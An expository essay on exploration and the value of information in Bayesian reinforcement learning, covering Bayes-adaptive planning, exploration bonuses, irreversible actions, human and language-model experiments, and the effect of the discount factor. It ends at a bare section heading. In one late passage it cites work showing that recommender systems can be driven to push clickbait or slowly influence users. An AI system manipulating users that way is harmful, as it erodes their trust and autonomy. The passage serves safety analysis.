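In a bandit problem, a choice changes only what the learner believes, and the next round offers the same arms. Most decisions also change the learner's situation. For example, a farmer who fells an orchard can't pick apples there next year. Information from such actions still has value, but the learner can use it only in situations it can still reach.

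### Planning over states and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes problems of this kind. At each step the learner is in a state s, chooses an action a, collects a reward R(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A learner that knows these probabilities can calculate the best plan, but one that doesn't can count its beliefs about them as part of the state. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto trace this approach to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Robert Kalaba. In *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) called the combined process a Bayes-adaptive MDP and studied ways of computing its solution.

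Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, write the beliefs as a table of counts, φ. The table has one entry for each combination of state, action and next state, and the entries include a few imagined observations that represent the prior. If braking on a bend has led to a skid once and to a safe turn three times, the learner gives the next skid a probability of 1/4. After another skid, the probability is 2/5. The best expected total from state s with beliefs φ then satisfies

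V(s, φ) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′) · V(s′, φ′) }.

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the fraction of the counts for s and a that belong to s′. The table φ′ is the old table with one added to the entry for the transition from s to s′ under a.

With a single state, only the beliefs change, and the equation reduces to a bandit problem. The equation has no term for information. Learning matters only through V(s′, φ′), and it raises that value only if better beliefs lead to better choices later. A learner that solves the equation therefore needs no exploration bonus, and adding one would make it explore more than is worthwhile under its own beliefs. Its early results can still look poor. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track, who loses time in the first race by braking a few times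 to test how slippery the surface is.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A neighbouring bush has better food with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty. Walking there gives a reward of −5, and the caterpillar has to take a bite to find out what the bush offers. Suppose that walking back also gives −5. At γ = 0.9, the trip is worthwhile only if a good bush gives at least 90 per step. At γ = 0.99, 28 per step is enough, so the caterpillar leaves a certain 21 per step for a bush with an expected reward of 2.8.

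Lidayan and colleagues split the value of any situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is the value of the learner's physical state under its initial beliefs, and the value of information is what its later observations add. A television that flips channels at random provides endless new observations, but their value is zero if they cannot help the learner earn more reward.

### Why the exact plan is out of reach

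The index theorem no longer helps because it requires the arms the learner doesn't play to stay unchanged. In an MDP, one action can change where the other actions lead by moving the learner to a new state. The learner has to plan over combinations of states and beliefs, and there are far too many. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number reachable after t steps at |S|^t, where |S| is the number of states. One of their standard test problems has only five states and two actions, but the formula gives about 95 trillion combinations after 20 steps. Duff and Barto cite Bellman's name for this difficulty, the "problem of the expanding grid".

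Duff and Barto tried to adapt the Gittins index to this setting by treating each state as its own bandit problem. Each action in the state is an arm, and one play lasts until the learner returns to the state. The learner takes the action with the highest index. Under this method, information has value only for improving later choices in the same state, so it is worth nothing if the learner never returns.

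### What the approximations do to the premium

The simplest approximation replaces every unknown probability with its current average, solves the resulting MDP, takes one action, updates the counts and repeats. This removes the premium because the learner assumes that it will learn nothing more, even when it plans hundreds of steps ahead. For example, it treats an untried success-or-failure arm with a uniform prior as one that succeeds exactly half the time, so it is indifferent at a payment of 1/2 for every discount factor. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 report in which Cozzolino and colleagues warned that this method may never discover a very good policy that looked bad at the outset.

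In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) plan with the average model but add a bonus of β/(1 + n) to the reward of each action, where n is the number of observations of that action in that state, including imagined ones from the prior. One more observation can shift the estimated probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so the most a learner could gain by updating its beliefs shrinks at the same rate. Kolter and Ng prove that with β = 2H², where H is the horizon and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bonus is always at least as large as this gain. Their learner's value then comes within any chosen margin of the Bayes-optimal value on all but a limited number of steps.

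The bonus in the theorem is a very loose upper bound on the premium. For H = 10 and a uniform prior over two outcomes, it starts at 200/3, or about 67, although no plan can earn more than 10. The proof still works if the bonus is capped at H. The exact premium on an untried success-or-failure arm over ten rounds is 0.198, and the bonus falls to that level only after about a thousand observations. In practice, people use a much smaller β and have to tune it. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) observe that the learner's early behaviour is very sensitive to the exact bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.

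Kolter and Ng also show why other researchers use larger bonuses. If a bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is some problem in which the learner has at least a 15 per cent chance of falling short of the best policy by a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps. Their proof uses one arm with a random reward and a slightly worse arm with a fixed reward. In the same situation, a discounted Bayes-optimal learner can settle on the worse arm for ever. A learner whose bonus shrinks like 1/√n can avoid this by exploring for longer than the Bayes-optimal learner would.

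Lidayan and colleagues describe a bonus that leaves the premium intact. The designer gives each record of experience h a score φ(h), such as the number of different places the learner has visited, and adds a bonus of γφ(h′) − φ(h) whenever the record grows from h to h′. In the discounted sum of these bonuses over a whole run, every later score is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting score remains, provided the scores are bounded. This changes every plan's total by the same amount, so the best plan for exploring is still the best. The bonus can help a system find that plan during training, but it cannot make excessive exploration worthwhile.

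**Tree search over beliefs.** Guez and colleagues search forward from the learner's present state and beliefs, through a tree of possible actions and results. Each simulation does the following:

1. Draw one complete model of the world at random from the learner's current beliefs.
2. Follow the tree, choosing actions by a UCB rule and drawing results from that one model.
3. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new branch and continue with a simple policy up to a fixed depth.
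4. Use the reward collected to update the average for every action along the path.

The simulated learner never applies Bayes' rule, but its averages match those of a learner that does. With the coin that has either two heads or two tails, only simulations that drew the two-headed coin reach the branch where the first toss is heads, so the average there already reflects what a learner would believe after seeing heads.

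The UCB bonus in step 2 only directs the search. It isn't added to the rewards, and the learner acts on the averages. Guez and colleagues prove that, with enough simulations, the plan approaches the Bayes-optimal one, and they confirmed this on bandit problems by comparing the results with Gittins indices. Tree search therefore recovers the premium, apart from errors due to too few simulations or too short a search. On an easy test problem, the method scored 388 and Kolter and Ng's bonus scored 386. In a maze that needed much more exploration, the scores were 965 and 185, although Guez and colleagues had tuned Kolter and Ng's bonus for each problem.

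Ma and Lee (2025) argue in *EUBRL* that adding a bonus to a reward estimate can mislead the learner while the estimate is unreliable. They instead take a weighted average of the two. If r is the estimated reward of an action, E is a measure of the learner's uncertainty about it, and P is E as a share of its largest possible value, the action scores (1 − P)r + PE. An untried action scores on uncertainty alone, and the weight shifts to r as evidence accumulates. This score equals r + P(E − r), so the method scores an action above r while E exceeds r and below r afterwards. Ma and Lee prove that, over long runs, the method's total loss against the best policy for the true world is close to the smallest that any method can guarantee. Bayes-optimality is a different target, so P(E − r) doesn't estimate the premium.

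de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, aim at the Bayes-optimal plan itself. They train a neural network on many sample tasks to summarise past experience as beliefs, and a planner uses those beliefs to simulate possible futures. The sample tasks take the place of the prior. More planning improved the results on a function-optimisation task and a small grid world, but exact planning remains intractable, and nobody can check the learned premium against an exact value outside small problems.

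### The premium goes to informative actions

So far, the learner has had to try an option to find out about it, so the uncertain option and the informative one have been the same. Suppose instead that there are two rounds, and option B is equally likely to pay 0 in both or 1 in both, but the learner sees none of B's payments until the end. Option A pays exactly 0.4 and reveals whether B pays 0 or 1.

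Choosing B twice is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Choosing A first is worth 0.4 in the first round. In the second round, the learner chooses B if its reward is 1 and A if it isn't, which is worth (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, for a total of 1.1. The learner therefore first chooses A, whose reward it already knows, over B, which is uncertain and has the higher expected reward.

A would still be worth choosing first if it paid anything above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the learner gives up 1/6 in the first round and expects to gain 1/6 in the second. With H rounds, the break-even payment is 1/(H + 1), so over ten rounds the learner would accept a payment as low as about 0.09 to observe B once.

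The learner can even be right to choose an option that it knows is never the best one. If we add an option C that pays 0.45 and reveals nothing, the best option is C if B is bad and B if B is good. But starting with A is now worth 0.4 + (1 + 0.45)/2 = 1.125, which is more than any plan that starts with B or C.

| Rule | First choice | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal plan | A | 1.125 |
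| Average model | B | 1.000 |
| Bonus for uncertainty about an option's own reward | B | 1.000 |
| Thompson sampling | B or C, with equal probability | 0.950 |
| Information-directed sampling | A | 1.125 |

Thompson sampling only plays options that are best in some possible world, so it never chooses A. In *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) designed the last rule in the table for cases like this. In each round, the rule picks the mixture of options with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to expected information about which option is best. Because only that information counts, the learner doesn't give up reward to learn irrelevant facts. But the ratio doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, so the rule would choose A even if there were only one round, when the information is useless and B has the higher expected reward.

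In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) reward the learner for learning how the world works. They prove that this reward fades to zero as the learner becomes certain, so the learner will not keep watching a noisy television forever. Until then, the method rewards knowledge whether or not it is useful.

### When there is no way back

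The premium depends on being able to drop an option that turns out badly. Suppose an arm pays either 0 or 1 in every round, with equal probability, and one play reveals which. At γ = 0.9, a learner that can return to a sure payment p is indifferent when p = 1/2 + (1/2)(0.9p), which gives p = 10/11, a premium of 0.409 over the arm's expected reward of 1/2. If trying the arm commits the learner to it permanently, the second term disappears, so the learner is indifferent at 1/2 and the premium is zero.

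Between these extremes, the premium depends on the chance q that the learner can return to the payment after a bad result. The indifference payment is (1/2)/(1 − 0.45q). With q = 0.9 the premium is 0.340, and with q = 0.5 it is 0.145.

Irreversibility can also make the premium negative if the learner can find out about the arm without committing to it. Suppose that choosing the arm is still permanent, but the learner will find out its true value after the first round whatever it does. Committing now is worth 5 in total. Taking the payment for one round and then choosing is worth p + 0.9 · (10 + 10p)/2, or 4.5 + 5.5p. The two are equal at p = 1/11, so the premium is −0.409. The learner would take a sure payment of 0.1 over an arm with an expected reward of 0.5, because taking the payment lets it learn the arm's value before deciding whether to commit.

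For the caterpillar, we can compare the lowest reward from a good bush that makes the trip worthwhile when it can return to the weed with the lowest reward when it can't.

| | It can walk back | It cannot walk back |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 90 | 239 |
| γ = 0.99 | 28 | 213 |

A longer horizon makes the caterpillar much more willing to explore if it can walk back. If it can't, even a caterpillar with γ very close to 1 should explore only if a good bush yields at least 210, ten times the weed's yield, because the chance of finding one is one in ten.

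### Learners that must try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They study asymptotically optimal learners, whose expected future reward, in any environment a computer could simulate, approaches the best attainable from whatever state they have reached. This is a weak requirement, because a learner that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there.

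The main theorem's only assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that the learner cannot reach a situation that pays nearly the maximum reward for ever. Under this assumption, for any event, an asymptotically optimal learner will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that the learner no longer has endlessly recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is eventually either destroyed or what the paper calls incapacitated.

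The proof rests on a possibility that the learner can never rule out. If it tries some course of action a hundred times and then stops for good, one computable environment matches everything it has seen but pays the maximum reward for ever after the hundred-and-first try. A learner that never makes that try falls short in this environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal learner must therefore keep trying every course of action for ever. If one of them has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the learner each time, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 0.005 per cent.

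The theorem covers Thompson sampling, so using it to fix the dogmatic priors described in the previous section carries this risk. However, the theorem doesn't establish when the disaster would happen, and it applies only to learners with a guarantee for every computable environment. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that these environments include worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, which nobody needs to prepare for. Cohen agreed that we can be fairly sure the laws won't change, but replied that even under more realistic uncertainty, we still have to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

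A Bayes-optimal learner explores only when it expects to gain, so it doesn't have to try everything. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the learner assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile, with an average value of 0.59 per step against 0.5 for the first action. But if a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the reward will never come rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The learner then never tries the second action again, even if that action would later have paid 1 forever.

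Another reader asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimal learners. Cohen answered that how much such a learner explores "all depends on its prior". In the caterpillar example, a small change in the prior can change the decision. If a good bush gives a reward of 30 and γ = 0.99, a caterpillar that is sure it can walk back will leave its weed. If it assigns a probability of just over 1 per cent to there being no way back, it will stay, and it can't find out which belief is right while it stays there.

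Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent, Mentee, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under its own beliefs, but sometimes hands control to the mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Because Mentee has a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over falls to zero, and its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proofs assume that Mentee's horizon stays bounded and that its prior gives some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's policy.

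Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where about a fifth of the squares held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The test didn't include a plain Bayes-optimal planner, so it doesn't show how much the mentor adds to one. The guarantee also covers only exploration. They note that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if its beliefs generalise badly to a situation the mentor never showed it.

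## Do people and trained systems show a premium that grows with the horizon?

A Bayes-optimal learner adds no learning premium to an option's value when it has one choice left, and the premium grows with the number of choices remaining. An experimenter can test for the same pattern in a person or a machine by fixing what the subject knows about each option and varying only the number of choices left. A subject who likes or dislikes uncertainty itself will do so in both short and long games, so only the difference between them is evidence of a premium.

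### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) tested this with the Horizon Task, described in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*. A player chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts differ and change from game to game. Single payouts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8 points. The game dictates the first four choices, and in games with unequal information the player must try one machine once and the other three times. The player then makes either one free choice or six, and knows from the start which it will be.

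The researchers analyse only the first free choice, because after that players have usually seen more of the machine they prefer, so its payouts and the amount of information about it no longer vary independently. From these choices they estimate an information bonus, the number of points by which the little-tried machine's average can fall short of the other's before the player is equally likely to pick either. Both machines are uncertain, so the bonus corresponds to the difference between the two machines' learning premiums.

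The bonus is larger when six choices remain than when one does. People also choose less consistently in the long games, even between machines they have seen equally often. Wilson and colleagues call the first effect directed exploration and the second random exploration, and conclude that people can control both. The finding has been repeated in later work with the same task, including *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, subjects picked either one apple or six from trees they had sampled unequally. With six to pick, they started with less familiar trees, even when those had a lower expected value. The effect was about equal across three age groups but modest, with the horizon accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in how familiar the first choice was.

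With one free choice, a Bayes-optimal player should take the machine with the higher average, so its bonus is zero. For six choices, the Gittins index at a matching discount factor of 0.83 gives an approximate answer. If the player starts with almost no idea of the averages, the premium is about 4.6 points for a machine seen once and 2.2 points for a machine seen three times. The player should therefore try the less-known machine unless its average is more than about 2.4 points lower. The exact threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the better-known machine's premium disappears by the end of the game.

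After seeing each machine twice, a discounted Bayes-optimal learner always takes the one with the higher average, because the two premiums are equal, but people sometimes take the lower one, and do so more often when six choices remain than when one does. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, such random exploration can come close to optimal performance if the amount of randomness is right. A player could then earn nearly the best possible total with hardly any premium, so total earnings are a poor measure of the premium.

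In a later version of the task, 34 players won points in one half of the session and lost points in the other. They favoured the little-tried machine more when losing, by about the same amount at both horizons, so the increase from one choice to six was about the same for gains and losses. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* includes single-choice games because subtracting them removes each person's general attitude to ambiguity. The stronger preference when losing is what we would expect if players began too pessimistic about gains and too optimistic about losses, since a prior has more influence on the estimate for a machine seen once than for one seen three times.

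The theory also predicts a larger bonus for people who care more about the future. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a link between patience and directed exploration across individuals, though a correlation can't establish that patience causes the exploration.

The Horizon Task is good evidence that people value information more when they can use it, but much weaker evidence that they calculate how much it is worth. A player who adds three points to the less familiar machine in every long game, whatever the noise or the prior, would produce the same result. The task also has only two game lengths, so it can't test the theory's more distinctive prediction that the premium rises quickly over the first few rounds and then ever more slowly.

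### Networks trained only on reward

Machines allow a stricter test, because researchers can choose the prior and compute the exact optimum. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind ran such a test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one round to the next, on two-armed bandits lasting 20 rounds. Each game used new arms drawn from a fixed distribution, such as success rates uniform between 0 and 1. The network saw its own choices and rewards but never the true rates, and training adjusted it to collect more discounted reward (γ = 0.95).

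Training can teach the network to follow Bayes' rule and to value the arm at a premium, even though it was given neither the rule nor a formula for the premium. Take the two-round example from earlier, with a sure payment of 0.52 and an arm whose success rate is uniform. Suppose the network tries the arm first in 600 games. About 300 of these tries succeed. If it stays with the arm in those games, about 200 of the second tries succeed too, because arms that succeeded once are mostly good ones. This proportion, 2/3, is the posterior mean after one success. In the other 300 games, the network takes the payment in the second round and collects 156. Its total is about 300 + 200 + 156 = 656, against 624 for taking the payment in both rounds. Training that favours whatever earned more will therefore favour trying the arm first, although the arm's expected reward is only 0.50.

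The same reasoning applies to longer games. A policy's average total reward over many training games estimates its expected total reward under the distribution that produced them. If that distribution serves as the prior, the policy with the highest expected total is by definition Bayes-optimal. The games have to vary, because if the same two arms appeared every time, the network could learn during training which was better and would have no reason to explore. The network also needs enough memory. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks that could see only the last few rounds did much worse.

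Mikulik and colleagues compared ten trained networks per task with a player that always chose the arm with the highest Gittins index. Because several policies can be optimal, they compared total reward over 500 games instead of individual choices. The totals were virtually indistinguishable, even in 30-round games. The researchers also translated each player's internal state into the other's. For a bandit with success-or-failure rewards, the Gittins player needs to store only the number of successes and failures on each arm. Its computation reproduced the networks' outputs well. The translation was less accurate in the other direction, probably because the networks' states also contained irrelevant information, such as the order of the results.

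This is the best evidence that training on reward alone can produce something close to the exact premium, but the comparison is lenient, because a network could often pick the wrong arm when two indices are nearly equal, as in Weber's two-drug example, and still match the total reward. The benchmark is also slightly off, because the Gittins index assumes a game that never ends, while these games stopped after 20 rounds. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 rounds ahead still counts 0.36 times as much as one now. Training also included a small term that encouraged varied choices, so reward was not quite the only influence.

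Mikulik and colleagues trained with a single discount factor and game length, so they did not test whether the premium grows with the horizon. The argument above implies that the premium should grow if the network is retrained on longer games, provided that training finds the optimum. They warn that training may not find it in more complex tasks.

### Language models playing bandits

Language models are trained on text about bandit problems, but most have not been trained by playing thousands of them for reward. Earlier studies found that these models often stick with whichever option has given the best rewards so far. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on five-armed bandits. Some models learned to imitate worked UCB calculations. Others learned by reinforcement, either from the bandit's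 rewards or from a reward for making the same choice as UCB. Training games lasted 50 rounds and test games lasted 300.

The table gives results for the larger model on arms with normally distributed rewards. "Greedy" means choosing the arm with the highest average reward so far.

| Player | Average reward, first 50 rounds | Greedy choices, first 50 rounds | Never picks the best arm after round 50 |
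|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 0.91 | 90% | 25% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 83% | 3% |
| Model before training | 0.55 | 49% | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 0.81 | 78% | 2% |
| Trained on worked UCB examples | 0.92 | 84% | 6% |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 0.92 | 85% | 8% |

The untrained model explored too much. It spread its choices so widely that it earned little, though it never gave up on the best arm. Training raised its reward and made it greedier, so this language model does not fit the description "greedy unless trained otherwise". The figures in the last column are rough because each comes from 64 games, and 8 per cent is only five games.

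Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasoning the models wrote before choosing. The model trained to match UCB's choices settled on its own formula, which appeared in 98 per cent of its explanations. UCB's bonus grows with the round number, but the bonus in this formula depends only on how often the model has tried the arm, so an arm that starts badly may never get another chance. Late in a game, UCB mostly picks the arm with the highest average, so the model could earn most of its imitation reward by doing the same.

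Chen and colleagues regard this as a flaw for long games. But a Bayes-optimal learner also abandons arms for good. Whether these models abandoned arms too early depends on how many rounds they had left, which the printed prompt doesn't include. It lists only how often the model has tried each arm and the average reward. A model that isn't given the horizon can't adjust its premium to it, so the experiment shows how training changes the models' exploration but not whether their exploration responds to the horizon.

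### Knowing what to look for

A learner can value information correctly and still gather the wrong information. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates these two abilities with a task in which gathering information never requires giving up reward. One of four buttons lights up red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three do so half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, which earn nothing, and must then name the biased button. In each round, some randomly chosen buttons are unavailable.

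The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the biased one. This produces more useful evidence than spreading the presses evenly, even though spreading them looks more like exploration. The optimal player succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. The 46 human participants averaged about 61 per cent over 4,600 games, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well as they did.

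Guiomar and colleagues measured how many games people and models lost by choosing buttons poorly and how many by misreading the evidence they had collected. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their button choices and 5.8 through their conclusions, while models that reasoned at length lost 5.1 and 2.9. Every model chose buttons worse than people did, and the difference was significant in all but one of the conditions tested. Longer reasoning cut the loss from bad conclusions by 10.9 points on average across eight models, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0.

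Players give up no reward to press a button, so the task can't measure a premium. It does measure how well a learner chooses information, which affects the premium because badly chosen information is worth less. The models also predate the strongest systems of late 2026, which may have closed the gap.

### Training across several attempts

Standard reinforcement learning for language-model agents rewards each attempt at a task separately, so an agent gains nothing from a failed attempt that teaches it how to succeed next time. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, instead trained a model on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task. A success on the second attempt counted 0.6 times as much as one on the first, and one on the third 0.36 times as much. Between attempts, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and kept it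 for the next try.

The model was Qwen3-4B. The table compares it with the best version trained on single attempts and gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated online store.

| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | Single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
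| | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the model trained across attempts does worse than the other model at first and much better later, as a learner would if it gave up early reward for information. Suppose a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, γ on the second and γ² on the third. The model trained across attempts then has the higher expected total when γ is above about 0.36 on MineSweeper and about 0.33 on Webshop. A myopic agent, which values only the first attempt, would prefer the other model on both tasks.

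Information probably explains only part of the gain. The entire Sokoban board is visible from the start, yet the model gains almost 12 points by the third attempt, so there it must be learning from its own planning mistakes. The written reflections also matter. When the model kept only a record of its earlier attempts, its Sokoban score after three attempts dropped from 55.9 to 34.8, below that of the model trained on single attempts.

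Jiang and colleagues also varied the discount between attempts. A higher value should make early exploration more worthwhile, but it did not always improve the final success rate. The best value was about 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 for MineSweeper. Varying the discount comes closer to testing the horizon than the bandit experiments above, since the discount sets how much later attempts count. However, success rates don't measure the premium, which is how much reward the agent would give up for a particular piece of information.

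### Turning the discount factor from 0.5 to 1

Telling a model to explore does not reliably improve its performance. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) prompted agents to try alternative actions in unfamiliar situations on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps. Success fell in eight of the twelve combinations of four training methods and three model sizes.

Hua and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with an extra reward for useful exploration, equal to the larger of two scores. The first estimates how well the agent's current notes equip it to finish the task. The second is the same estimate after the agent adds what it has just seen, multiplied by γ² because looking takes one step and going back takes another. An exploratory step therefore increases the extra reward only if the new information raises the estimate by a factor of more than 1/γ². Before this stage,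 they had taught the models to undo an action, so that a wrong turn didn't spoil the rest of the task.

They repeated the training with seven values of γ and recorded the average number of steps per task. The benchmarks were household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), phone apps (AndroidWorld) and desktop programs (OSWorld). The second column follows from the formula.

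| γ | Improvement needed (1/γ²) | ALFWorld | WebShop | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.78 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.04 | 17.3 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 19.6 | 17.9 | 21.6 | 20.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 22.5 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.95 | 1.11 | 31.8 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 43.9 | 38.7 | 44.8 | 42.6 |

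The number of steps rises with γ on every benchmark, and roughly doubles between 0.9 and 1. The absolute numbers are less reliable, because elsewhere the paper reports different figures for the same method on ALFWorld (58.5 steps) and WebShop (33.2), though its figures for AndroidWorld and OSWorld are consistent. The counts also include the steps spent completing the task, not only the exploration before it.

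As γ and the number of steps rose, success improved up to a point and then fell, and Hua and colleagues chose a γ of 0.9 as the best compromise between success and speed. They attribute the decline to redundant information that interfered with the agent's decisions. Good's theorem rules out such a decline for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and loses nothing by gathering information. These agents meet neither condition, because extra steps use up a limited budget and a model can make worse choices when its notes contain more.

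The sweep comes closest to testing whether a trained system explores more as its horizon grows, but γ enters through a reward that the designers wrote. Raising γ directly increases the reward for exploring, much as a larger constant increases the bonus in UCB, so the agent could explore more even if it ignored later rewards. A cleaner test would reward only the finished task, tell the agent how many steps remain, and measure how much immediate reward it gives up for the same information as that number changes.

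## Does shortening the horizon reliably remove the premium?

Hua and colleagues' agents took fewer steps when trained with a lower discount factor γ. This suggests that shortening a system's horizon is a simple way to stop it from giving up reward for information. For an exact agent, a one-round horizon removes the premium completely, because there is no later choice for the information to improve. With two or more rounds, the premium is positive whenever the learner can see the result, can act on it and cannot get the same information by giving up less reward. Its size depends on both the prior and the horizon.

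### A wide prior can outweigh a short horizon

When one play reveals an arm's value and the prior on that value is uniform with half-width w, the premium over H rounds is w(√H − 1)/(√H + 1). The table compares a narrow prior with one ten times as wide.

| Rounds (H) | Premium, w = 1 | Premium, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 8.2 |

A learner with two rounds and the wide prior has a premium of 1.7, about twice that of a learner with 100 rounds and the narrow prior. The narrow prior's premium stays below 1 at any horizon, so a two-round learner whose prior is at least six times as wide always has the larger premium.

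Shortening the horizon also does little until it is already short. Going from 100 rounds to 50 lowers the premium by only 8 per cent, and the horizon must fall below six rounds to halve the premium. Shortening reduces the premium more on noisy arms. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.5 divides the premium on a normal arm by about 6 if one play reveals the arm's mean, but by more than 15 if the noise variance is 100 times the prior variance.

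A designer can choose the horizon but usually doesn't know the width of the system's prior. A trained network's effective prior comes from the tasks it trained on, and for a language model nobody has written it down. A horizon that makes the premium negligible for one option may leave a large premium on another that the system knows less about.

### A myopic learner still takes uncertain options

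A learner with no premium values an uncertain option at its expected reward and takes it whenever that is the highest on offer, so it isn't cautious. Suppose an arm's average reward is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 16, and the alternative is a sure payment of 5. A myopic learner takes the arm because its expected reward is 6, although there is a 45 per cent chance that the payment is better. A learner with 100 rounds also takes the arm, and the two choose differently only when the payment is between 6 and 14.2.

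If an action does its harm late, a shorter horizon can make it more attractive. Suppose a farmer expects a new pesticide to add 10 tonnes to this year's harvest, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will cut next year's by 100 tonnes. If next year's harvest is discounted by γ, the expected total is 10 − 20γ, so the farmer uses the pesticide only if γ is below 0.5. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the same point about recommender systems. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now but erodes trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead always recommends it, and one that plans further ahead doesn't. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence users slowly and profit from it. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

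Steadily shortening or lengthening the horizon can reverse a choice twice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork with two branches. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ², where γ is the discount factor.

| γ | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.0 | Left |
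| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 | Left |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |

As γ rises, the agent switches to the right branch at γ = 0.28 and back to the left at γ = 0.72. At low γ, it gives the gain of 50 little weight. At high γ, it gives the gain and the loss that follows nearly equal weight. In between, it counts much more of the gain than of the loss. A designer who lowered γ from 0.9 to 0.5 to make the agent safer would move it from a branch that gains 10 to one that gains nothing in total.

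The agent in this example knows every reward, so its premium is zero at every γ. The figures stay the same if we replace the sure loss of 50 with a one in ten chance of losing 500. The agent with γ = 0.5 then takes an uncertain branch that the agent with γ = 0.9 refuses, and neither has a premium. Samiei and colleagues' second fork has a delayed jackpot on the right with no loss after it, and the choice changes only once, at a γ of about 0.47.

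### When the horizon in the settings is not the one in the behaviour

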